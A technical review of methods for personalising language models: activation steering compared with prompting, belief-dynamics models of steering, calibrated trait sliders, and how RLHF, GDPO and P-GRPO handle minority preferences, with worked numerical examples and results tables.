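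Only the equal-length methods kept coherence above 75, and one trait often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods produced no sign of the requested traits on the email and summary tasks. The equal-length methods became more coherent as the number of vectors grew, so a higher total strength might have recovered some expression of the traits.

The study had no prompting baseline, so it can't show that asking would have worked better. The nearest comparison is the MATO experiment, which used different preferences and scoring. In that experiment, adding four written preferences to the prompt nearly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's pass rate, so prompting still worked with four preferences at once.

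### Fifty behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did compare steering with prompting. They chose 50 behaviours, from using double spaces to impersonating Marie Curie, and gave each system 1,000 questions per behaviour. The prompts followed a simple template beginning "You are", followed by a description of the persona. GPT-4.1 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

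| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates, vegans or religious people | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge a role requires. Naming Marie Curie in the prompt lets the model draw on what it has learned about her, while adding a vector at one layer apparently changes the style without bringing in the biography. The third row matters most for representing people who disagree, because a vegan or a religious person has a set of connected beliefs as well as a manner of speaking.

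Steering also damaged the answers. Coherence averaged 49, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44, compared with about 80. As steering strength rose, coherence fell steadily, while expression of the trait rose and then fell. The averages cover all trials, so they may include strengths that were too high. The distance between the examples with and without a trait did not predict how well its vector worked, but vectors made from more examples tolerated higher strengths.

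The paper also compares steered Llama with prompted GPT-4.1, which can't show which method works better because the models differ too. It reports hallucination scores more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, but this may be because a stronger model is worse at making things up on request. One chart of the differences names Llama-2-70B, not GPT-4.1, as the prompted model. The paper lists fine-tuning as a third method but gives no scores for it.

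### Vectors that imitate a prompt

A prompt changes a model's activations too, so a developer can measure that change and try to reproduce it. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take an answer the model wrote when prompted with an instruction, such as to flatter the user. They run that answer through the model with and without the instruction and compute the difference in activations. The instruction strongly changes the activations at some tokens and hardly changes them at others.

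Their method therefore lets the strength vary from token to token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha\,\max\!\big(0,\; w^{\top}h_i + b\big)\,z.$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $z$ is the steering direction, and $w$ and $b$ determine where to apply it. If $w^{\top}h_i + b$ is 2 at one token and $-1$ at the next, then with $\alpha = 1$ the first activation shifts by $2z$ and the second doesn't change. Training adjusts $z$, $w$ and $b$ to bring the activations as close as possible to those produced by the prompt. The most successful version does this at every layer.

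The table compares this version with prompting and with an ordinary steering vector added at one layer. The persona test covers evil, flattery and hallucination, and both steering methods were set to match the coherence of the prompted answers. AxBench tests whether a model can work each of 500 concepts into its answers, and its scores, from 0 to 2, also reflect fluency and relevance.

| Test and model | Ordinary vector | Prompt | Imitation of a prompt |
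|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, Llama-3.2-3B | 28.9 | 91.5 | 92.5 |
| Personas, Llama-3.1-8B | 30.2 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| Personas, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8 | 71.6 | 83.9 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-2B | 0.178 | 0.731 | 0.871 |
| AxBench, Gemma-2-9B | 0.322 | 1.075 | 1.120 |

The ordinary vector did far worse than the prompt in every row, so better steering may be able to do more than it did in the Columbia study. The imitation beat the prompt in every row, but by a clear margin only for Qwen and the smaller Gemma, whose gain came with a noticeable loss of relevance.

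AxBench also tested fine-tuning on the same models. Full fine-tuning scored 0.714 on the smaller Gemma, and standard adapters scored 0.641 on the smaller model and 0.602 on the larger one, all below prompting. Training used only 72 examples per concept, so these scores are weak evidence of how fine-tuning performs on larger datasets.

Steering did less well on instructions about format and layout. With Gemma-2-9B, the prompt produced the requested format 86% of the time and the best steering method 72%. On three other models, the best steering method either beat the prompt or came within four points of it. Some of these instructions contain a number, such as "include two sections", and a single direction for "sections" cannot represent the number. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the proposed method beat prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality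 and emotion with all three models, but prompting did better on AxBench.

Prompting and steering together produced higher format accuracy than prompting alone. Adding a single-layer version of the imitation to the written instruction raised accuracy from 86% to 93% for Gemma-2-9B and from 62% to 86% for Mistral-7B, though Mistral's coherence fell from 82 to 76.

In the persona and format tests, the training examples came from the model's own prompted answers, with most of the failures removed. The method therefore needs a prompt that already works at least sometimes. It can make the model follow a written request more consistently, but these tests aren't evidence that vectors can express things that words can't.

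### Steering with real users

A vector could still help people who don't write good prompts. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, had 14 people use four chatbots, all running Gemma-2-9B, for tasks such as choosing a present or planning a trip. Participants first rated their own preferences, for example between budget and luxury. The first chatbot responded only to what the user typed. The second added a slider for the steering strength. The third set the strength based on two or three choices the user made between sample answers, and the fourth adjusted it whenever the user sounded dissatisfied.

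Bo and colleagues measured the preference expressed in each reply by comparing it with Yelp reviews, for example of cheap and expensive places. The correlation between these measurements and the users' own ratings was 0.03 without steering, 0.46 with the slider, 0.59 with the sample choices and 0.14 with automatic adjustment.

This is weaker evidence for steering than it looks, because the chatbot without steering never received the users' ratings. Participants started from a fixed question and typed whatever follow-ups they liked, so the study didn't test a prompt such as "I prefer budget options". In the version with sample choices, the steering strength was almost unrelated to the replies, with a correlation of 0.04. Something else, perhaps the users' own messages, must account for much of the match between the replies and their preferences.

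Only the version with sample choices received significantly higher satisfaction ratings than the chatbot without steering. The slider scored about the same as plain prompting. Participants rated their favourite steered chatbot well above the unsteered one, but using the highest of three ratings favours steering even if the differences are partly noise.

The interviews help explain the mixed ratings. One participant liked the slider because it saved them from repeating the same request, while another found it easier to type out their thoughts and let the model deal with them. A third worried that users and the chatbot might understand a label differently, and preferred to choose between answers.

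### A shift in belief

Prompts and steering vectors may work through the same mechanism. The account of prompting in an earlier section treats the prompt as evidence about where the text comes from. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to steering. On this account, the model believes to some degree that a certain behaviour, such as answering as a narcissist, is the right one. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the behaviour, while a steering vector changes how likely the model considers the behaviour before seeing any evidence.

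If $P$ is the probability that the model shows the behaviour, the effects add up in the logarithm of the odds:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{k}.$$

Here $b$ reflects the model's initial belief, $m$ is the steering strength and $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ weight steering and examples respectively. Because $k$ is below 1, each further example counts for less.

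Suppose $b=-4$, $a=2$, $\gamma=1$ and $k=0.5$. The formula then gives these probabilities:

| Steering strength | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 12% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |
| 3 | 88% | 98% |

Each step in steering strength adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the probability changes slowly at first, then rapidly, then slowly again. Reaching a probability of 50% takes 16 examples without steering and four at a strength of 1.

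Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a psychopath and a moral nihilist. Each prompt contained up to 128 example answers that fitted the persona, followed by a new statement for the model to agree or disagree with. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's average behaviour at 0.98. It also predicted how many examples it took to make the persona's answer the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

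This is strong evidence for a threshold, at least when the model has only two possible answers and the developer averages over many questions. The relationship did not hold at very high strengths, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The account also implies that neither a prompt nor a vector of any strength can produce a behaviour that the model has no representation of.

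### Setting a strength slider

On this account, a slider marked from 0 to 100 could easily mislead its users. Moving it from 20 to 30 might change almost nothing, while moving it from 50 to 60 might change most of the answers. The effect of a setting also depends on the conversation. If Ben's recent messages are full of refrigerant pressures, the setting he chose at the start may now push the model over the threshold.

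The middle of the scale is ambiguous too. A 50% probability of agreeing with a statement means that half the model's answers agree and half don't, not that each answer half agrees. On a contested question, a slider set midway between two political positions might therefore produce a mix of partisan answers from both sides when the user expects moderate ones.

Experiments on longer texts show that steering can give gradual control, depending on the method. After excluding settings that badly damaged fluency, *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) found that three personality traits became steadily stronger as steering strength rose. By contrast, *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) found that its scaling factor worked almost like an on/off switch, while changing the number of steered layers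 gave smoother control. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) found that any steering, even at moderate strength, lowers a model's overall performance somewhat.

A developer can measure the effect of each steering strength and label the settings by that effect. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with a small trained network that shifts the activations towards a described trait. They try a range of strengths on ten questions, score how strongly the answers show the trait and fit a curve to the results. To get a score of 60, the system uses the strength at which the curve reaches 60.

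With Qwen3-8B, requests for flattery scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 produced average scores of 13, 37, 56 and 81 on new questions. Across seven traits and three models, the average error was between 4.7 and 6.2 points. But only 14 to 22 of the 28 levels requested from each model were within the range the curves covered. For optimism, each model could reach only one of the four levels.

The curves also don't transfer between models. A flattery score of 40 needed a strength of 0.38 in Llama, 1.11 in Qwen and 0.30 in Gemma. After Qwen's steering network was trained further, the strength needed for a score of 60 fell from 1.49 to 0.87. The scores are averages, so an individual answer can be far from the target. Jin and colleagues tested only short answers to single questions. If Bigelow and colleagues are right about the effect of context, a curve measured this way may become inaccurate during a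 long conversation.

### What a vector adds to words

The best reason to use a vector is that its strength can be adjusted by degrees, which are hard to specify in words. But a prompt can also support a slider. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) gave 60 people a chatbot with sliders for eight personality dimensions and wrote the chosen values into the prompt, along with a definition of each of the five levels. This is the better method to try first because it works with closed models. A calibrated vector is worth the extra work if the written levels are too coarse or inconsistent.

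How much context a vector saves depends on what it replaces. Ben's request for technical detail is only a few words long, so replacing it saves almost nothing. Replacing a long history of his writing saves far more, but a short written summary saves most of that context too and keeps facts that a vector might lose. A vector has an advantage in long conversations, where models can lose track of an instruction, because the system applies the vector again at every token.

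Traits that are hard to describe are the most interesting case and the least tested. Sample answers can help someone like Ana set the strength of a trait the developer has already chosen. *DimSteer* (2026) also finds the traits. It has the model write several drafts, finds the main directions in which their activations differ, labels these directions and offers them as sliders. Users can then discover a preference by moving a slider and reading the result. But once a direction has a good label, users could put that label in the prompt instead, so a fair test of the vector would compare it with that prompt.

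## Does a shared training objective suppress minority preferences?

When annotators disagree, ordinary preference training combines their choices into one score. Wang and colleagues at Apple argue that this suppresses rare preferences in favour of common ones, and that prompts and user vectors do not fix this. Their method, P-GRPO, changes how reinforcement learning scales the rewards of different groups of users.

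A reward model trained on choices from people with different preferences can lose the minority's preference, and reinforcement learning can then exaggerate the majority's lead. There is strong evidence for both effects, but it is much less clear that reward scaling suppresses minority preferences.

### How a reward model counts votes

Suppose annotators compare $n$ responses to the same question, two at a time. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating one of the others:

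$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y'),$$

where $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of annotators who prefer $y$ to $y'$. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on such mixed choices ranks the responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

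The proof is short in the version by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the training loss is at its minimum, each response satisfies

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \succ y').$$

The left side adds up the wins that the reward model predicts for $y$, and the right side adds up the wins $y$ actually has. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so it must also have more actual wins. Ernst Zermelo derived this equation in 1929 while working out how to rank tournament players.

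The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. Real reward models score all responses with the same weights. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this restriction can make a simple reward model rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

The Borda count favours the majority's choice when there are only two responses, but it can favour a compromise when there are more. Suppose annotators are ranking responses to the earlier question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. 55% rank broad expansion first, expansion with exemptions second and current access third. The other 45% rank expansion with exemptions first, current access second and broad expansion third.

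| Response | Against broad expansion | Against exemptions | Against current access | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand broadly | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Expand with exemptions | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Keep current access | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Exemptions get the highest score, although most annotators prefer broad expansion. A shared reward therefore doesn't always give the majority's preferred response the highest score. It favours responses that few people rank low, which can make an assistant bland.

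The majority could also get the outcome it prefers by lying. If the 55% claimed to prefer current access to exemptions, the Borda count for exemptions would fall to 45% and broad expansion would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators have an incentive to lie in this way whenever they know their choices will shape a model.

The result also depends on which responses the developer includes. Language models often produce many versions of one answer. If the set contained nine paraphrases of the case for broad expansion, and annotators chose between paraphrases at random, each paraphrase would have a Borda count of 51.0% and exemptions would have 50.5%, even though nobody's opinion about streets had changed.

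Borda counts also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less. If each of 80 richer students gains one point of benefit from this change and each of 20 poorer students loses ten, the group loses 120 points overall, even though the comparisons favour the change 80 to 20.

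### From four to one to a million to one

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. The best-fitting reward model gives A a lead of

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39.$$

This still records the size of the minority, since a lead of $\ln 4$ means that A wins 80% of comparisons. The next stage of training can destroy that information. The policy learns to maximise

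$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model and the second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from it. The policy with the highest value is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of A become

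$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = e^{(\ln 4)/0.1} = 4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576.$$

A preference that a fifth of annotators hold now appears in about one in a million answers. The table shows how often the policy would write A for other splits among annotators.

| Annotators who prefer A | Policy writes A, $\beta = 1$ | Policy writes A, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
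| 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the suppression of minority preferences "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They stress that it happens even when the reward model captures the annotators' preferences perfectly, so collecting more comparisons would not prevent it.

Setting $\beta$ to 1 preserves the split among annotators only if the starting model is equally likely to write A and B. If it writes B nine times out of ten, the optimal policy writes A only 31% of the time, although 80% of annotators prefer it. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from two models, one response was often far more probable than the other. They suspect length is a cause, because each extra token lowers a response's probability.

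Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the policy maximises the average of $r(x,y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(x,y)}$, which gives an 80–20 split regardless of the starting model's preferences. When the bonus applied to all possible text, Llama-2-7B sometimes repeated itself or wrote nonsense. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the bonus only for responses that are plausible under the starting model. This reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% for Llama-2-7B and 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

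The million-to-one figure describes the end point of training, and developers usually stop well before it. Stopping early weakens the effect, but training still pushes the model in the same direction. Some exaggeration is also desirable. If 80% of annotators spot the correct translation of a sentence, the model should give that translation every time. But a shared reward also exaggerates the majority's preference when annotators differ only in taste.

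Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the annotators' choices with the majority's verdict before training the reward model, which makes things worse for a minority by removing the preferences of the 20% who prefer B. Nash learning from human feedback, a newer approach, trains the policy directly on pairwise preferences without a reward score. It handles cycles of preferences better, but when 80% prefer A to B and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model, its best policy also writes A every time.

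### Telling the reward who is judging

Now suppose the 80% are householders like Ana, who prefer a short answer, and the 20% are heating engineers like Ben, who prefer a technical one. The reward model receives the annotator's group $g$ and computes $r(x,y,g)$. If annotators pick their own group's favourite 95% of the time, the short answer's reward is higher by $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$ for householders and lower by the same amount for engineers. With the same small KL penalty that almost eliminated technical answers before, the policy now almost always gives Ben one.

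The policy also needs the group as an input. If only the reward model receives it, the policy must give everyone the same mix of answers, and the short answer's average lead is $0.8 \times 2.9 - 0.2 \times 2.9 \approx 1.8$. Householders would then outvote engineers by more than in the original example.

Group labels work best when people within a group agree. If the group is "conservatives" and they split 80–20 on a tax, the same calculation suppresses the preferences of a fifth of them. Smaller groups reduce the problem but leave less data for each group.

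Developers who have no labels can try to infer the groups. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons from each annotator are in principle enough to identify which types of people are among the annotators, but one is not. They also describe a method that fits several reward functions whose combined choices match the observed split. In the 80–20 case, a function favouring A would get a weight of 80% and one favouring B would get 20%.

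A more modest goal is to find out where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model the criterion behind each judgment. The scores spread out where the two criteria conflicted. A developer can treat a wide spread as a reason not to train on an average, but can't tell from it which answer suits Ben.

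### Predicting a belief before answering

Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO) builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO) and aims to reproduce the disagreement within a group. In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) first measured what DPO does when annotators disagree. They tracked the reward margin, which is $\beta$ times how much training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The margin rose during training for the most common opinions, but for the least common it was negative and kept falling.

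A simple calculation predicts this. If 80% of people choose answer A and 20% choose answer B, the DPO loss is lowest when the margin is $\ln 4$ for people who chose A. The chosen and rejected answers are swapped for people who chose B, so their margin is $-\ln 4$. A model with no information about who is choosing cannot make both margins positive.

GDPO lets the model state a belief $b$ before it answers:

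$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_b p(b \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, b).$$

For a question about the European Union's response to climate change, the belief might be "somewhat good job" or "very bad job". The loss has two parts. One compares the model's probability for each belief with the share of the group that holds it, and also trains the model to write the belief out in words. The other is the DPO loss with the belief added to the prompt:

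$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x, b_c) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, b_c).$$

$b_c$ is the belief that the chosen response $y_c$ expresses, and $\Delta(y)$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of a response $y$ given that belief. Someone who thinks the EU has done badly and someone who thinks it has done well now supply training examples with different prompts, so their choices no longer contradict each other. *A-IPO* (2025), a paper on a related method, notes that GDPO becomes ordinary DPO if there is only one belief. NVIDIA also uses the abbreviation GDPO for an unrelated technique that combines several rewards.

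Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on questions from international opinion surveys. GPT-3.5 reworded the questions and wrote a response for each possible opinion, and the survey results determined how often each opinion was the chosen one. The table shows the average distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the country's, where 0 is a perfect match. Every row except the last is for Pythia-2.8B, a small model.

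| Method | United States | Pakistan | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 0.477 | 0.480 | 0.499 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.122 | 0.126 | 0.137 |
| DPO | 0.352 | 0.328 | 0.386 |
| GDPO | 0.068 | 0.083 | 0.087 |
| GPT-4o with five examples | 0.528 | 0.552 | 0.531 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the model matched each country's mix of opinions fairly closely, but DPO then moved it away from that mix. This is good evidence that preference training itself can distort a distribution the model has already learned. Reward margins for rare opinions fell during DPO training but rose during GDPO training.

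Most of the improvement in the distribution comes from the first part of GDPO's loss. When Yao and colleagues trained with only that part, the distance still fell substantially, while training with only the belief-conditioned DPO loss had little effect. The first part resembles the loss used with SubPOP, which trains a model directly on the share of a group that gave each answer.

A model can state the right belief and then give an answer that doesn't match it. GPT-4o judged that only 57% to 59% of the GDPO model's responses expressed the opinion that model had just stated, compared with 39% to 47% for DPO. The prompts are also a weak baseline, because their examples were chosen at random and GPT-4o is far behind current models, which estimate opinions much better.

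GDPO also came closest to the real distribution of star ratings when it generated film reviews. But each experiment covered a single group, so Yao and colleagues had to train a separate model for each country. The training data also has to state the beliefs, which most preference datasets don't. GDPO draws each belief from the group's distribution, so it can represent Pakistan's range of views over many answers, but it doesn't infer what an individual Pakistani user thinks.

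### GRPO and P-GRPO

P-GRPO modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The "group" in GRPO is a set of answers to the same prompt, not a group of people.

For each prompt, the model writes $G$ answers and a reward function scores them. GRPO converts each reward $R_i$ into an advantage:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_G}{\sigma_G},$$

where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $G$ rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size.

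Wang and colleagues object that this discards information about what a reward means for a given kind of user. Concise answers may be easy to get right and earn high rewards, whereas specialised technical ones may be hard and earn low rewards. P-GRPO therefore compares each answer with all the past rewards for the user's preference group $p$:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

It updates the historical mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ after every answer, so it doesn't have to store the old rewards. Both formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.

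Suppose the model writes four answers for Ben. The rewards for these answers have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.14, while past rewards for users like him have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| GRPO advantage | −1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| P-GRPO advantage | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

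GRPO ignores the two middle answers because they are average for this prompt. P-GRPO reinforces them because they are better than what engineers usually get. Wang and colleagues show that the new advantage is a rescaled version of the old one plus a constant:

$$\tilde A_i = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sigma_p}\,\hat A_i + \frac{\mu_G - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

In the example, P-GRPO multiplies each GRPO advantage by 0.71 and then adds 0.5.

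### Does GRPO suppress anyone?

In the formulation by Wang and colleagues, GRPO samples all $G$ answers for one prompt and one user preference. It therefore compares Ben's answers only with each other, and the best of them gets a positive advantage however low engineers' rewards usually are. The case for P-GRPO would be strong if GRPO compared Ben's answers with Ana's, because training would then discourage a technical answer with a reward of 0.4 when short answers average 0.8.

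Wang and colleagues support their argument with an example in which an answer either passes, with a reward of 1, or fails, with a reward of 0. If a share $\rho$ of answers pass, the average size of the GRPO advantage is about

$$2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}.$$

This is 0.6 for both an easy preference with a 90% pass rate and a hard one with a 10% pass rate, and 1.0 when half the answers pass. Wang and colleagues conclude that GRPO suppresses preferences with extreme pass rates and that P-GRPO corrects this.

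P-GRPO's formula gives the same advantages as GRPO in this example. The historical mean for a group with pass rate $\rho$ is $\rho$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, so a pass gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\rho}$ and a failure gets $-\sqrt{\rho/(1-\rho)}$. The average sizes are again 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. The example also doesn't take into account how many people are in each group, so it isn't about minorities. A tiny group with a pass rate of 50% would have the strongest signal.

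Neither formula changes how often a group appears in the training data. If 5% of the prompts come from engineers, so do 5% of the comparisons under both algorithms. A developer who wants engineers to count for more can include their prompts more often.

### Does the added constant matter?

The constant that P-GRPO adds looks important, since it turns an advantage of 0 into 0.5 in Ben's example. Over many samples, though, adding the same constant to every answer has no effect on what the model learns. Suppose the model can give only two answers and writes the technical one 25% of the time. If an answer has advantage $c$, the update to the technical answer's score is $0.75c$ when the model writes it and $-0.25c$ when it writes the other. The average update is

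$$0.25 \times 0.75c - 0.75 \times 0.25c = 0.$$

Reinforcing every answer equally makes them compete for the same probability, and the gains cancel out.

P-GRPO's constant is slightly more complicated because it contains $\mu_G$, which depends on the answers the model has just written. GRPO subtracts a mean that includes the answer's own reward, which multiplies the average update by $(G-1)/G$. The $\mu_G$ term reverses this reduction. The factor is the same for every user, so it acts like a small change in the learning rate.

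There are two exceptions. First, GRPO clips updates that would change an answer's probability too much, which can prevent the constant from cancelling, though Wang and colleagues report that this almost never happened in their training runs. Second, GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so the same constant has a larger effect on each token of a short answer. A positive constant therefore favours shorter answers, and a negative one favours longer answers. The constant will often be positive, because rewards rise during training and the historical mean lags behind. This could matter for reviews, but hardly for a task where every answer is a single letter.

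Apart from these exceptions, the two algorithms differ mainly in what they divide by:

$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{1}{\sigma_G}\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R], \qquad \text{P-GRPO: } \frac{1}{\sigma_p}\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R].$$

Here $\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the change in the model's weights that would raise the expected reward for that prompt fastest. The GRPO formula is approximate because $\sigma_G$ also depends on the sampled answers. Both algorithms move the model in roughly the same direction for any one prompt, but they weight prompts differently.

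If engineers ask two questions, one with a pass rate of 50% and one with 90%, GRPO divides by about 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the easy question gets two thirds more weight. P-GRPO divides by the spread of all engineers' rewards for both questions, so they get equal weight. This may well improve training, but it would do so for a majority group too.

### Film recommendations

The main experiment used MovieLens-1M, a dataset of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people. The model read a user's profile and viewing history and had to pick the film the user watched next from four options. The other three were random films that the user hadn't watched. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

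| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served groups |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational Preference Learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Stratified GRPO also scales rewards by group, but uses the current batch of training data instead of the whole history. Variational Preference Learning, which infers a hidden preference vector for each user, was almost as accurate as P-GRPO but served some groups much worse than others.

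P-GRPO's improvement over GRPO was statistically significant ($p = 0.009$), while Variational Preference Learning's narrowly missed the usual threshold ($p = 0.054$). These tests compare each method with GRPO, so they don't show that P-GRPO is more accurate than Variational Preference Learning, and the difference of 0.35 points is tiny. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups is a rough measure of fairness, because it can shrink when the best-served group gets worse results, and the worst-served group may be a large one.

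Wang and colleagues formed the ten "preference groups" by clustering users by age, gender and occupation, not by their preferences. The prompt already included these details, and the reward depended on what the individual user watched. GRPO in this experiment therefore had the personal information that a shared reward lacks, so the comparison can't show that P-GRPO repairs the loss described by the Borda theorem.

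A chart in the paper shows a smaller advantage for P-GRPO than the table does. The accuracies reported with the chart are 63.79% for GRPO and 65.77% for P-GRPO, a difference of about two points instead of almost four. The chart covers tests with 4 to 11 films to choose from, which may explain the lower accuracies if the table covers only tests with four.

The chart also includes Qwen3-8B without GRPO or P-GRPO training, given the same profile and history in its prompt, but Wang and colleagues don't report its exact accuracy. That number would show how much either method adds to prompting, which comparing the two methods with each other can't show.

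### Random groups

If P-GRPO works by using differences between groups, it should stop working when the groups are meaningless. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing some or all of the group labels with random ones. They also varied the number of groups.

| Groups | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| One group for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| Ten demographic groups | 75.7% | 11.3 points |
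| Ten, with half the labels random | 74.3% | 12.0 points |
| Ten, with all the labels random | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| Twenty demographic groups | 75.7% | 6.9 points |
| Fifty demographic groups | 74.1% | 26.9 points |

The best evidence for P-GRPO is that its accuracy falls steadily as the labels become less reliable, and that almost all of its advantage over GRPO disappears when the labels are random. With fifty groups, some probably have too few users to give a stable average.

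Two rows show how uncertain the results are. Training with random groups should work much like training with one group for everyone, because random groups should all have about the same mean and spread. Yet the accuracies differ by one point and the gaps by more than eight, probably in large part because of chance differences between training runs. Chance could also easily explain the 1.2-point difference in the gap between GRPO and P-GRPO, but less easily the 3.6-point gain in accuracy from using real labels instead of random ones.

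It is unclear how the demographic groups produce that gain. Suppose the right film earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the worst- and best-served groups have accuracies of 70% and 81%. Their standard deviations are then 0.46 and 0.39, so P-GRPO gives the best-served group about 17% more weight. This adjustment is small, and it favours the group that already gets the best recommendations. The gain could also come from a better-fitting average, which would make the updates less noisy. A direct test would keep GRPO's mean for each prompt and change only the standard deviation it divides by.

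### Generated text

Wang and colleagues also trained models to write music reviews, book reviews and descriptions of the next song a user would play. The table shows how much the models' output overlapped with the reference text, measured by ROUGE-1.

| Task and model | GDPO | GRPO | P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music reviews, Qwen3-8B | 0.566 | 0.608 | 0.627 |
| Music reviews, Gemma-2B | 0.530 | 0.604 | 0.613 |
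| Book reviews, Qwen3-8B | 0.499 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Book reviews, Gemma-2B | 0.401 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Next song, Qwen3-8B | 0.385 | 0.434 | 0.465 |
| Next song, Gemma-2B | 0.251 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

P-GRPO scored highest in every row, though four of its six leads over GRPO were below 0.01. GDPO scored lowest, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its learning from fixed preference pairs instead of the model's own answers. The test also can't show whether GDPO achieved its purpose of reproducing a range of opinions, because it measures word overlap with a single reference text. P-GRPO training hardly affected general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, changed by at most 0.1 points for Qwen and 0.6 for Gemma.

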